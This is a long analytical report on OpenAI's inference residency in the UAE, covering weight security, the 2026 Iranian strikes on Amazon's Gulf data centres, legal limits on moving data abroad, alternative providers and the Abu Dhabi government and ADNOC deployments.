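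The same risks exist wherever OpenAI puts its models, including Europe and the United States. The UAE differs in who may own the equipment and in how much of the technology sector the state controls.

The partners have described their safeguards only in general terms. Under the plan for Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Oracle operate the computing cluster, which would let them control the software even if G42 owned the hardware. Cisco is to provide "zero-trust" security, in which every person and machine has to prove its identity before connecting, even inside the data centre. The Commerce Department set security and reporting conditions for G42's chips but didn't explain them in detail in its announcement.

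Encryption can protect weights on disk or in transit to a data centre. Recent Nvidia GPUs can also keep data encrypted until it reaches the chip, and release it only after the chip has proved what software it is running. OpenAI argued for this kind of protection in a 2024 post on securing AI infrastructure, and proposed that only authorised GPUs should be able to decrypt a model. In its help article on residency, OpenAI doesn't describe how it protects the copies in the UAE.

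Limiting how much data can leave the machines is a simpler defence. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. But a model's answers are tiny by comparison. A 300-token reply takes up about 1.2 kilobytes, so a million replies a day come to 1.2 gigabytes. If OpenAI capped outgoing traffic at ten times that amount, copying the weights over the network would take:

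1,000 gigabytes ÷ 12 gigabytes per day ≈ 83 days

The thief would also have to use nearly all of the permitted traffic, which monitoring software should detect. The cap would not stop someone from stealing the disks, so it works only alongside encryption and physical security.

OpenAI could also limit its losses from theft by keeping its newest models out of the UAE. A thief there in late November 2026 would probably have obtained GPT-5.6, not GPT-6. OpenAI hasn't given security as a reason for the delay, and a shortage of GPUs or the time needed to prepare each model for a new region would explain it equally well.

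## Iranian strikes and the risk of depending on one country

A customer that keeps both its data and its AI processing in one country depends on that country's data centres staying open. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. More than eight months later, Amazon still hadn't restored normal service in either country. OpenAI probably doesn't use Amazon's data centres for its UAE service, but the ones it does use could face the same danger.

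### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states after US and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). The attacks affected Amazon's cloud business the next day.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its UAE region into three "availability zones". Each has one or more data centres, separate from those in the other zones, so a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running. According to status notices from AWS (2026), "objects" struck a data centre in one zone at about 4:30 pm UAE time on 1 March and started a fire. The fire department then shut off the building's power, including its generators. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* puts the attack early in the day, perhaps because AWS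 uses US Pacific time.

At first the zones worked as intended, and customers who ran their software in more than one zone were largely unaffected. About 17 hours after its first notice, AWS reported trouble in a second UAE zone. A zone in Bahrain failed at almost the same time.

Amazon had designed S3, its main file storage service, to survive the loss of one zone. With two zones down, many attempts to save or retrieve files failed. The third zone still had power, but for a time customers couldn't start new virtual machines anywhere in the region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans failed because they rely on the zones to back each other up, and two were lost together.

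The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that the attacks disrupted about 60 AWS services. Customers of banks, payment companies, ride-sharing apps and food delivery apps noticed the effects. One of the disrupted services was Amazon Bedrock, which runs AI models for customers, so its disruption is the closest precedent for an attack on OpenAI's UAE service. AWS also listed AWS Backup and AWS Elastic Disaster Recovery, which customers use to prepare for such emergencies, among the disrupted services.

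AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of how long repairs in the UAE would take.

| Date in the UAE | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery is several hours away |
| 2 March | Recovery will take at least a day, and customers should restore their backups abroad, "ideally in Europe" |
| 3 March | Drone strikes caused the damage, and recovery will be "prolonged" |
| 30 April | Restoring normal operations will take several months |
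| 15 September | AWS can't recover data stored only in the first zone it lost |

AWS's Bahrain region fared worse. The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reported a second disruption there later in March. In April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole Bahrain region became unavailable. AWS announced in September that it couldn't recover any data stored only in Bahrain.

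CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* refers to losses in both countries, but the confirmed loss in the UAE is limited to one zone. In September, AWS was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones. A copy of its status page from 13 November, 257 days after the first attack, still listed both regions as disrupted.

The same page describes a more usual kind of failure on 11 November, when a software problem disrupted AWS in Tokyo, mainly in one zone, and engineers fixed it in less than six hours. Most backup arrangements are meant for failures of that kind, in which the buildings and the data survive.

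### Iran's targets and the redesigned campus

Iran appears to have deliberately targeted at least one of the sites, Amazon's data center in Bahrain. Iranian state media said it was targeted for supporting the U.S. military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). AWS said only that a drone had struck close to the building.

The Slop, a website, reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had declared 18 American technology companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, to be military targets. It also mentioned a reported strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. The site is a weak source, so both reports need confirmation. If true, they would matter to OpenAI's customers because Microsoft and Oracle are OpenAI's most plausible hosts in the UAE.

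The evidence of a threat to OpenAI's own project is stronger. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of the site, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has targeted during the war.

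Reuters also reported on 11 September that the UAE was revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE. Four sources said the project would now probably consist of data centres spread across the country, instead of a single site of 26 square kilometres. Officials were considering:

- building some of the data centres underground, and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains
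- installing interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles
- using blast-resistant concrete and adding backup power and cooling

Stan (2026) presented the change as settled in the headline, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, but Reuters couldn't establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing. Two sources expected the first phase to continue at the original site, with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, but that the details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. Construction can therefore be on schedule while the plan for later phases changes.

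Inference is easier to spread across several sites than training. Training a large model usually requires thousands of GPUs with very fast connections between them, but the few GPUs that hold one copy of the model can answer a prompt on their own. A company can therefore put separate copies in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Fujairah. OpenAI would also have to protect a copy of the weights from theft at each additional site.

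### If one UAE site fails

OpenAI commits in its help article to keeping GPU work and backups in the selected region, which here is the whole UAE. If OpenAI ran its models at two sites in the country and a drone disabled one, it could move the Abu Dhabi bank's requests to the other without breaking this commitment.

The second site needs enough free GPUs to take over the work. If both sites normally use 70% of their capacity, the surviving one suddenly faces 140% of what it can handle. It can serve about 71% of the requests, and the rest have to wait or fail. If a company divides the work equally among several sites, it can work out how much of its capacity it can safely use:

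maximum normal use = number of surviving sites ÷ total number of sites

| Sites | Maximum use if one might fail | Maximum use if two might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | No site would be left |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |

Amazon lost two of its three UAE zones. To survive the same loss without turning requests away, OpenAI would need three times as many GPUs as its customers normally use. That would be expensive, but OpenAI could use the spare GPUs for customers without inference residency, whose requests it can send abroad in an emergency. It could also ask UAE customers to switch temporarily to the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

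The bank's stored data is safe only if OpenAI keeps a copy at a site the drone didn't hit. The bank should ask how far apart the storage sites are and whether they share a power supply.

The same question applies to encryption keys that a customer manages itself. The attacks disrupted Amazon's key management service in the UAE, among other services. If the insurer's only usable key were in a damaged data centre, OpenAI might have an intact copy of the conversations but be unable to decrypt it.

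The service could also fail even if every GPU in the country is undamaged. OpenAI may handle logins and route requests abroad, so a user in Abu Dhabi may need a working international connection to reach a GPU in the same city. If an attack cut enough of the UAE's undersea cables, users there might be unable to use the local GPUs.

### If every UAE site fails

If no GPUs are available in the UAE, OpenAI can either stop serving customers with inference residency or process their content abroad. Processing it abroad would break the residency commitment unless the customer had agreed to it. The commitment restricts where OpenAI can run the model but does not guarantee that the model will be available. The bank's contract should therefore specify whether requests will fail or go abroad in an emergency, who decides, and how soon OpenAI will notify the bank.

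Moving is technically simple for the API. The bank can prepare a second project with "Global" geography and have its software switch to OpenAI's general address. It could test this with invented complaints before an emergency. The insurer would find it harder to move its ChatGPT workspace, because OpenAI describes no way to move one to another region. It might have to open a new workspace elsewhere, without the old conversations and files.

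The law is the larger obstacle. In March, AWS urged customers to move out of the Middle East to its American, European or Asian regions, depending on their residency rules and how much delay they could accept. Amazon has only one cloud region in the UAE, so a customer that left it but stayed with Amazon had to send its data abroad. AWS later said it had notified the relevant authorities, but notifying them didn't give a bank or hospital permission to export regulated data.

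Under the Central Bank's Article 6, a bank needs approval and each customer's prior written consent before it shares confidential data abroad. The Central Bank could perhaps approve the transfer within hours of an attack. A bank couldn't collect thousands of signatures that quickly, so it would have to ask for consent in advance, for example when customers open accounts. It could also limit emergency processing to complaints with all identifying details removed.

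A hospital has fewer options under the health data law. It could ask its regulator now whether an exception would cover the destruction of a data centre. If no exception applied, doctors would have to write discharge summaries themselves until OpenAI restored the local service.

Storage is easier to protect than inference. A bank could keep an encrypted backup in Europe and the key in the UAE. The European provider couldn't read the data or identify anyone from it, so the bank would have a reasonable argument that it wasn't sharing confidential data. A hospital would have a weaker argument, since the health data law also restricts storage abroad. Encryption wouldn't help either of them run inference abroad, because the model needs readable text.

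### Can customers manage the risk?

Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reports that speakers at a technology forum in June argued that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. This is evidence more about investment than reliability, because a company can keep building in a country for ten years and still have its service there interrupted for several months.

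Amazon's experience is better evidence for the optimists. The attacks badly damaged its data centres, but prepared customers could survive the loss. AWS said in September that most of its UAE customers had been able to resume operations, using backups or data they could still reach.

However, these customers recovered by moving to other AWS regions, all of which are outside the UAE. Inference residency is for organisations that can't freely move their processing abroad, and the stricter their rules on location, the less they can rely on the method that worked for most of Amazon's customers.

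Additional sites within the UAE help, but Iran can attack several of them in the same war. If two data centres each have a 1% chance of being lost in a year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. In a war the losses are not independent, so the chance of losing both can be far higher. Amazon lost its second UAE zone within a day of the first.

The length of the outage matters as much as its likelihood. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attack will disable every UAE site for 257 days, the time between the first strike on Amazon and its November status page:

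257 days × 24 hours × 1% ≈ 62 hours

The average loss would be about 62 hours a year, or nearly eleven outages like the one in Tokyo. The 1% is an assumption, and nobody can estimate the real figure with much confidence. Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that protecting critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary" and called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for the Gulf states.

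The harm from an outage depends on what the customer uses the model for. The bank's software handles about 3,300 complaints a day. If an employee needs ten minutes for each, the bank would need about 70 people to do the work by hand. That would be expensive and unpleasant, but the bank could do it for a few weeks if it had trained them. Letting the model approve payments or monitor patients without a backup system ready would be much more dangerous.

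Customers with UAE storage also risk losing data permanently, even if they don't have inference residency. They can reduce this risk by saving important answers and files in their own systems, ideally in a different part of the country from OpenAI's copies. The risk of using UAE inference residency seems manageable for a bank or hospital that already keeps its official records elsewhere and can work without ChatGPT for several months. An organisation that can't stop using the model or send its data abroad needs a second AI system in the UAE that doesn't depend on OpenAI, though that system could fail in the same attack.

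## How the UAE service compares with the alternatives

A UAE organisation that finds OpenAI's local service too limited can use the company's American or European region instead, or buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft. It can also run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own GPUs or on a provider's GPUs in the UAE. The newest models are mostly available only abroad, and the options that keep the most data in the country require more work from the customer.

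### OpenAI's American and European regions

As of 23 November 2026, OpenAI listed 30 models for Chat Completions, the endpoint that the Abu Dhabi bank uses for its complaints. It ran only three of them in the UAE: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the United States and Europe it also ran five newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

The bank can't use the GPT-6.1 models in a UAE project, because OpenAI supports them only with American or European data residency. OpenAI's documentation has no such restriction for the three GPT-6 models, so a UAE project can apparently use them, with storage in the UAE and processing abroad.

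European customers have limits too, since they can't use Fast mode, which costs more and returns answers sooner, with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Sol. The documentation also didn't list GPT-6.2 Sol for any region, although the model was on OpenAI's price list two days earlier, so even American customers who want residency may have to wait a little for a new model.

The 10% surcharge applies in all these regions, so the bank would save money abroad only by choosing a cheaper model. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says it is nearly as capable.

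OpenAI also commits to decrypting requests inside the American and European regions, but makes no such commitment for the UAE. Its commitment on location is therefore more complete for the European service, but a Dubai hospital that can't send patients' records abroad can't use that service to process them.

The UAE may also have lost its lead over other countries. According to the German edition of OpenAI's release notes, API customers in India, Japan and Australia could run GPT-6 Luna in their own country from 10 November. OpenAI's documentation of 23 November still listed no local processing in those countries, so one of the two is probably out of date.

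If the release notes are right, a bank in Mumbai can run a newer model locally than a bank in Abu Dhabi can. The Mumbai bank also gets a broader commitment, because OpenAI promises to keep both "request processing" and inference in the chosen country. The Abu Dhabi bank could ask for the same commitment in its contract.

### How far the UAE models trail

The table compares the newest model in UAE workspaces with the newest model OpenAI had released by the same date. The release dates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI's *Changelog*.

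| Date | Newest model in UAE workspaces | Newest OpenAI model | Time between the two releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (24 April) | 134 days |
| 31 August | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | GPT-5.6 (9 July) | 210 days |
| 30 October | GPT-5.6 Luna (9 July) | GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) | 109 days |
| 26 November | GPT-5.6 family (9 July) | GPT-6.2 Sol (by 21 November) | Up to 135 days |

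The gap was widest in the summer, when the press was reporting the launch. It narrowed in October and then widened again. MacRumors (2026) reported on 23 November that OpenAI was adding a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary ChatGPT conversations, including for Enterprise customers.

API customers who need a large model are further behind. For difficult replies, the bank would probably use GPT-5.5, which came out about seven months before GPT-6.2 Sol.

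UAE workspaces waited between 129 and 180 days after release for GPT-5.5, and between 93 and 104 days for GPT-5.6 Luna. If GPT-6 Astra takes a similar three to six months, it would reach the UAE between December 2026 and March 2027. This forecast is uncertain because it rests on only two models, and OpenAI has not announced a date.

OpenAI hasn't explained the delay in its help article or API documentation. The possible reasons are all inferences:

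- **Too few GPUs.** Luna's early arrival in the UAE fits a shortage of local GPUs, as does OpenAI's apparent choice of another small model for India, Japan and Australia. A shortage doesn't explain why the UAE lacks GPT-6 Luna, since OpenAI already runs GPT-5.5 there, which is probably larger.
- **Security.** Theft of the weights would matter more with GPT-6 Astra, which has reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, according to tbreak. This is a weaker reason to hold back the smaller models.
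- **The US government.** OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government might also influence when OpenAI sends a model's weights abroad, but there is no direct evidence that it delayed a UAE release.

Customers who waited to run Luna in the UAE avoided its launch price of $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. OpenAI cut that price by 80% in July, before the model was available there. Before the surcharge, processing the bank's monthly complaints would have cost $380 at the launch price, compared with $76 now.

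### Microsoft's regional and global deployments

Customers who buy OpenAI's models through Azure can select Microsoft's UAE North region, but this doesn't always keep processing in the UAE. With a global deployment, Microsoft may process prompts in any Azure region that has the model. With a regional deployment, it processes them in the region the customer selected. "Data zone" deployments keep processing within a larger area, such as the European Union.

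Microsoft's June 2026 tables show how much this choice matters in UAE North:

| Deployment | Payment | OpenAI model versions | Newest model that generates text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Per token | 38 | GPT-5.4 |
| Global | Reserved capacity | 20 | GPT-5.5 |
| Regional | Reserved capacity | 8 | GPT-5.1 |
| Regional | Per token | 4 | None |

Microsoft offered GPT-5.4 in UAE North only as a global deployment, so it could process the complaints in Sweden or Texas. An engineer at the bank who selected that region and model could wrongly assume that the model runs locally. Reserving capacity doesn't guarantee processing in the UAE, because reserved capacity can also be global.

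GPT-5.1, the newest text model that Microsoft ran locally, was only four weeks older than the GPT-5.2 that OpenAI offered in the UAE that month. OpenAI has since added newer models. Microsoft launched GPT-5.6 on Azure only in global and data zone deployments. It added a data zone for Asia-Pacific at the same time, but none for the Middle East. Microsoft may have expanded its UAE list since June, and its current tables would show any additions.

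Of the four models with regional, per-token pricing, three produce embeddings and the fourth, Whisper, turns speech into text. None of them can write a reply. OpenAI's own API stores audio in the UAE but doesn't process it there, so the insurer could use Microsoft to transcribe customers' phone calls locally and then send the text to OpenAI's UAE endpoint.

Reserved capacity suits large, steady workloads, because the customer pays for it even when it is idle. The bank receives 100,000 complaints a month, or one every 26 seconds on average, and GPT-5.2 takes about five seconds to answer each one. If the bank handled them one at a time, its reserved capacity would be idle about 80% of the time.

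A regional deployment also doesn't guarantee that all data stays in the country. According to the anonymous reply to Ramakrishnan's forum question, abuse monitoring and telemetry might send metadata and parts of prompts abroad, and Microsoft had set no public date for keeping these functions local. OpenAI's UAE customers must use a setting that keeps nearly all their content out of abuse logs, so OpenAI's published terms look stricter on this point.

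Microsoft promises on its deployment page to keep stored data in the customer's "geography", and gives "Middle East & Africa" as an example. The bank should therefore also confirm that its contract specifies the UAE as the storage location.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Organisations that want a ready-made assistant can also consider Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams. Zawya reported that Microsoft had announced it would process Copilot interactions in its Dubai and Abu Dhabi data centres from early 2026, but only for "qualified" UAE organisations. The UAE was one of 15 countries in Microsoft's plan for local Copilot processing.

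These announcements describe what Microsoft intended to do, so the insurer should get written confirmation that the option is active for its account before relying on it. It should also ask Microsoft whether "processing", which sounds broader than OpenAI's commitment on GPUs, includes text extraction, web searches and abuse monitoring.

Where Copilot processes data can also depend on which company's model it uses. In November 2026, Lamanna announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that European organisations would be able to use Anthropic's Claude models within the boundary, which is Microsoft's commitment to keep customers' data in the region. A UAE customer should therefore ask whether local processing covers Claude as well as OpenAI's models.

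Microsoft also planned to launch Agent 365 in its UAE data centres in October, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft launches Copilot Studio agent governance in UAE*. Agent 365 is management software that helps organisations track and secure their AI agents, so its location doesn't show where the agents' models run.

### Amazon, Anthropic and Google

In September, tbreak told UAE businesses that they could try GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's API, Azure or Amazon Bedrock, though access from the UAE doesn't mean that the model runs there. It became available on Bedrock on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

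Bedrock can spread requests across several Amazon regions, either worldwide or within a fixed geography, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Amazon's model documentation lists geographic options for GPT-5.6 Luna in the United States and India, but not in the UAE. Amazon's UAE region was still disrupted in mid-November after the Iranian strikes, so it would be a poor choice for a new local service even if it had the models.

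Amazon runs GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in India and moves requests only between Indian regions, such as Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). If Mumbai failed, an Indian bank could continue in Hyderabad without sending anything abroad. A bank in the UAE wouldn't have that option because Amazon has only one region there.

An organisation that prefers Google's Gemini models, or wants to buy Claude directly from Anthropic, should ask those companies whether choosing a UAE region restricts where the model runs or only where they store data. Microsoft's tables show that customers can't tell this from a region's name.

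### An open-weight model on Telnyx's GPUs

Telnyx, an American communications company, has offered inference on its own GPUs in Dubai since July 2026. Its first model there was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Because Telnyx runs the model itself, it doesn't need to send prompts to Moonshot.

Telnyx's *In-Region GPU Infrastructure Comes to the UAE* says that data is "stored and processed entirely in-region". Taken literally, this is a much broader promise than OpenAI's. But it comes from a marketing page that, unlike OpenAI's help article, doesn't go through the individual steps. The bank should ask Telnyx to put the promise in its contract.

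Telnyx's storage option keeps usage logs in the UAE, whereas OpenAI may keep usage data abroad.

Telnyx customers choose the storage location and the inference location separately, and Telnyx stores data in the United States by default. A developer could therefore run every prompt on the Dubai GPUs while the transcripts are stored in the United States. This can't happen with a ChatGPT workspace, because OpenAI's customers need UAE storage before they can get UAE inference.

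The Dubai service is most attractive for phone calls. Telnyx says it can run speech recognition, the language model and speech generation in the same facility, which shortens the pauses in a conversation.

Telnyx lists compliance with American, European and industry standards, such as HIPAA for American health data. These don't replace the UAE's own rules, so a hospital or bank would need the same legal checks as with OpenAI. US authorities could probably use warrants to get data held by Telnyx too. Neither of Telnyx's announcements includes a price for Kimi K2.6. The bank would also have to test whether the model handles complaints as well as GPT-5.5 does.

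### Hosting an open-weight model

OpenAI released its own open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Customers can run them in Abu Dhabi on one to eight Nvidia B200 GPUs reserved for their use, according to Oracle's *OpenAI gpt-oss Models Available on B200 Dedicated AI Clusters in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Oracle operates the hardware, and OpenAI doesn't need to receive the prompts.

A hospital could go further and put the model on its own server. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has about 120 billion weights, and OpenAI released it in a compressed form that uses about half a byte for each:

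120 billion × 0.5 bytes = 60 gigabytes

That fits easily on one B200, which has about 180 gigabytes of memory. The hospital could extract text from its scanned letters, run the model and store the discharge summaries in the same building. No data would have to leave the country, and the system would keep working if an attack cut the UAE's undersea cables.

The cost is harder to justify for a small workload. Suppose the bank buys a two-GPU server for $100,000 and uses it for four years. It pays about $290 a month for electricity and $8,000 a month for an engineer to maintain the system. These figures are assumptions, but they show where the money goes:

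| Item | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Server | $2,080 |
| Electricity | $290 |
| Engineer | $8,000 |
| Total | $10,370 |

The bank would pay OpenAI $2,090 a month to process its 100,000 complaints with GPT-5.5 in the UAE. Its own server would become cheaper only at about 500,000 complaints a month. GPT-5.6 Luna may be a fairer comparison with gpt-oss-120b, because both are fairly small models. The bank would need to process more than 12 million complaints a month for its own server to match Luna's cost.

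The bank would also have to update the software, block misuse and replace broken parts. It might have to wait for the GPUs, because their exporter needs a US licence. Kimi K2.6 is much larger than gpt-oss-120b, so hosting it would take several GPUs and cost more.

### Choosing between them

The table combines OpenAI's documentation from late November with Microsoft's model list from June and the other providers' announcements.

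| Option | Where the model runs | Models | Who operates the hardware | What may leave the UAE | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, UAE | UAE | GPT-5.6 family in ChatGPT; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in the API | Not disclosed | CPU work, system data | ChatGPT: no listed surcharge. API: per token, plus 10% for newer models |
| OpenAI, US or Europe | US or Europe | Up to GPT-6.1 in the API | OpenAI or its suppliers | All content | Same surcharge rules |
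| Microsoft, regional | UAE | Up to GPT-5.1 | Microsoft | Possibly telemetry and parts of prompts | Reserved capacity for text models |
| Microsoft, global | Any Azure region with the model | Up to GPT-5.5 | Microsoft | Prompts and answers during processing | Per token or reserved capacity |
| Copilot, local option | Dubai and Abu Dhabi, if active | Customer should confirm | Microsoft | Customer should confirm | Copilot licence |
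| Telnyx | Dubai | Kimi K2.6 | Telnyx | Nothing, according to Telnyx | Not in its announcements |
| Oracle | Abu Dhabi | gpt-oss | Oracle | Depends on the contract | Reserved GPUs |
| Own server | Customer's building | Any open-weight model that fits | Customer | Only what the customer sends out | Hardware, electricity and staff |

OpenAI's UAE service suits organisations that want a capable model running on local GPUs and can accept some CPU processing abroad. For the insurer's office staff, using it is easier than building a chat system around an open-weight model. If they already work mostly in Word and Outlook, Copilot may be more convenient, provided Microsoft confirms local processing.

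The bank should probably start with OpenAI's UAE endpoint if it can get a contractual commitment on decryption. Microsoft's regional service makes more sense for a company that has enough work to keep reserved capacity in use, or one that needs local speech recognition. Telnyx is worth testing for a call centre.

A hospital has the best reason to run its own model, because the health data law covers every stage of processing. If the hospital has no engineers to maintain one, Oracle's reserved GPUs are a reasonable compromise, but the hospital would have to check what Oracle processes or stores outside the UAE.

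Retailers and law firms that can lawfully send their data abroad will usually do better with OpenAI's European region or its general address, which offer newer models. Other organisations can send only some of their work abroad. The bank, for example, could use GPT-6 Astra abroad to draft advertisements and analyse published reports, and process customers' complaints on GPUs in the UAE.

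## The Abu Dhabi government and other customers

The Abu Dhabi government, the best-documented user of inference residency in the UAE, uses the service to check food import applications against its regulations. ADNOC, the emirate's state oil company, also plans to run OpenAI's models inside the country, apparently under a separate arrangement. Most of the other UAE customers that OpenAI has named were using its products before it offered local inference.

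### Customers before local inference

When OpenAI publicised its UAE storage option in November 2025, it also named organisations that already used its technology. Middle East AI News listed nine of them:

- the technology group G42
- two Abu Dhabi state investors, Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council
- the property developer Aldar
- Tabby, a financial technology company in Dubai
- Khalifa University, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, NYU Abu Dhabi and UAE University

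A week earlier, OpenAI had made its first announcement of a UAE customer, the aviation group Emirates, which planned to use AI across the company.

Two state investors and four universities were willing to use OpenAI when it had made no commitment to local GPUs in the UAE, so they are not evidence that inference residency attracted customers. The list has no bank or hospital, which would fit the idea that the location of processing deterred them. But OpenAI could name only customers that agreed to publicity, and a bank may prefer not to disclose its suppliers.

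In its August 2026 report on inference residency, Middle East AI News named most of these organizations again and described them as users of OpenAI's data residency service. It had earlier reported only that they were deploying OpenAI's technology. OpenAI offers a choice of storage region for new ChatGPT workspaces, so a university that already had a workspace in November 2025 may still have its conversations stored abroad.

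OpenAI's general statements about demand don't show a change either. It told The National (2025) that UAE companies were adopting AI "at a remarkable pace", and El Hamzawi used the same phrase in the August statement that tbreak published. In November 2025, OpenAI said its UAE user base had tripled in a year, but that figure appears to include ordinary ChatGPT users, who can't get residency of any kind.

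### The agreements of 2 November 2026

Sam Altman visited Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 and met the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, who then watched the signing of four agreements. *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the agreements based on a statement from the Abu Dhabi Media Office. *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds education to the areas they cover, presumably because one of them includes schools.

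| Parties | Purpose | Do reports place the computing in the UAE? |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI | Check routine applications against regulations | Yes, through OpenAI's inference residency |
| ADNOC, OpenAI and G42 | Plan oil and gas fields, and connect production with sales | Yes, on computing that G42 provides |
| Mubadala, OpenAI and Inception42 | Analyse investments and assess risks | No location given |
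| Inception42 and OpenAI | Bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools | No location given |

Inception42 is a subsidiary of G42, so G42 is involved in at least three of the agreements. It also works on the government project.

### Checking food imports

The government calls its project Machine-Readable Government. The Department of Government Enablement leads it, and the first pilot is running at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority. According to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026), the system converts written policies into rules that software can use, checks each application against them, and links the result to the policy clause it is based on.

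Suppose a regulation allows frozen chicken into the emirate only with a health certificate issued in the 60 days before arrival. The department could turn that sentence into a rule that specifies a product, a type of document and a time limit. When an importer applied, the model would find the date on the certificate and the system would compare it with the arrival date. If the certificate was issued 75 days before arrival, the system would report a problem and cite the clause, and an official would decide what to do.

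Putting regulations in a common format would also let software find conflicts, for example if one department accepted certificates for 60 days and another for only 30. Officials could test a proposed 45-day limit on last year's applications to see how many more would have failed.

CairoScene reports that the system's AI processing runs through OpenAI's UAE inference residency, on GPUs in UAE data centres and under local cybersecurity requirements. Stanciuc also says it uses OpenAI's local inference service. Text extraction from importers' PDFs could still happen abroad, unless the government negotiated stricter terms. The government keeps ownership of the data the system generates, which is not used to train AI models.

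Routine approvals that used to take days of manual review could take minutes, at any time of day. This is a forecast, and the reports include no measured times from the pilot. The time saved also depends on how quickly officials act, because they still make the final decisions.

For example, an official who spends 12 minutes on each application can handle 40 in an eight-hour day. If the AI check cuts the time to two minutes, the same official can handle 240, and a backlog of 120 applications would take half a day to clear instead of three days. Many importers would still wait hours for an answer. The software could check an application at midnight, but the importer would get a decision only when an official was at work.

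The government doesn't intend the system to make decisions on its own in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect people's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. This could rule out automatic decisions in some of the planned uses, which include construction permits, licences for businesses and freelancers, staff rules and procurement. For instance, a freelance licence can determine whether a person may work independently. The AI could still check the application if an official made the decision.

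It is less clear how widely the government uses OpenAI's models. CairoScene reports active use cases across 40 government entities but doesn't specify how many of them use OpenAI or its UAE GPUs. Since food imports are the first pilot, the figure may count other AI projects or work at an earlier stage. The project is part of a 2025–2027 digital strategy with a budget of AED13 billion (about $3.5 billion), but the reports don't give OpenAI's share. The government plans to connect the system to TAMM, its platform for more than 1,200 public and private services, which would make it available to many more people.

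In October, CairoScene reported that the Abu Dhabi government would train 23,000 of its employees in AI by 2027, in a programme developed with OpenAI, Microsoft and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

### ADNOC's agents on G42's computers

ADNOC announced the largest industrial project of the four during ADIPEC, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi. The company plans to use OpenAI Frontier, a platform launched in February 2026 that businesses use to build and manage AI agents. *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agreement runs for several years, but that the companies have not disclosed its value or when the system will start.

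The agents will first help plan the development of oil and gas fields. Such a plan typically sets out where to drill, what equipment to build and how much the field should produce over its life. ADNOC says the system could produce a complete plan in hours instead of months, with human experts overseeing major decisions. This is a forecast, but even a fast first draft would let engineers compare many more options before choosing one.

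ADNOC wants to connect its planning with refining, sales and trading at a later stage. Agents would analyse supply, demand, prices and profit margins before the company extracts the oil. The agreement also includes employee training and cybersecurity work through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme.

ADNOC said it would use "in-country inference infrastructure in the UAE", according to a statement quoted in Webindia123's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026). (The article calls G42 a subsidiary of Inception42, but Inception42 is a subsidiary of G42.) Stanciuc adds that G42 will provide the computing. Neither report mentions OpenAI's inference residency by name.

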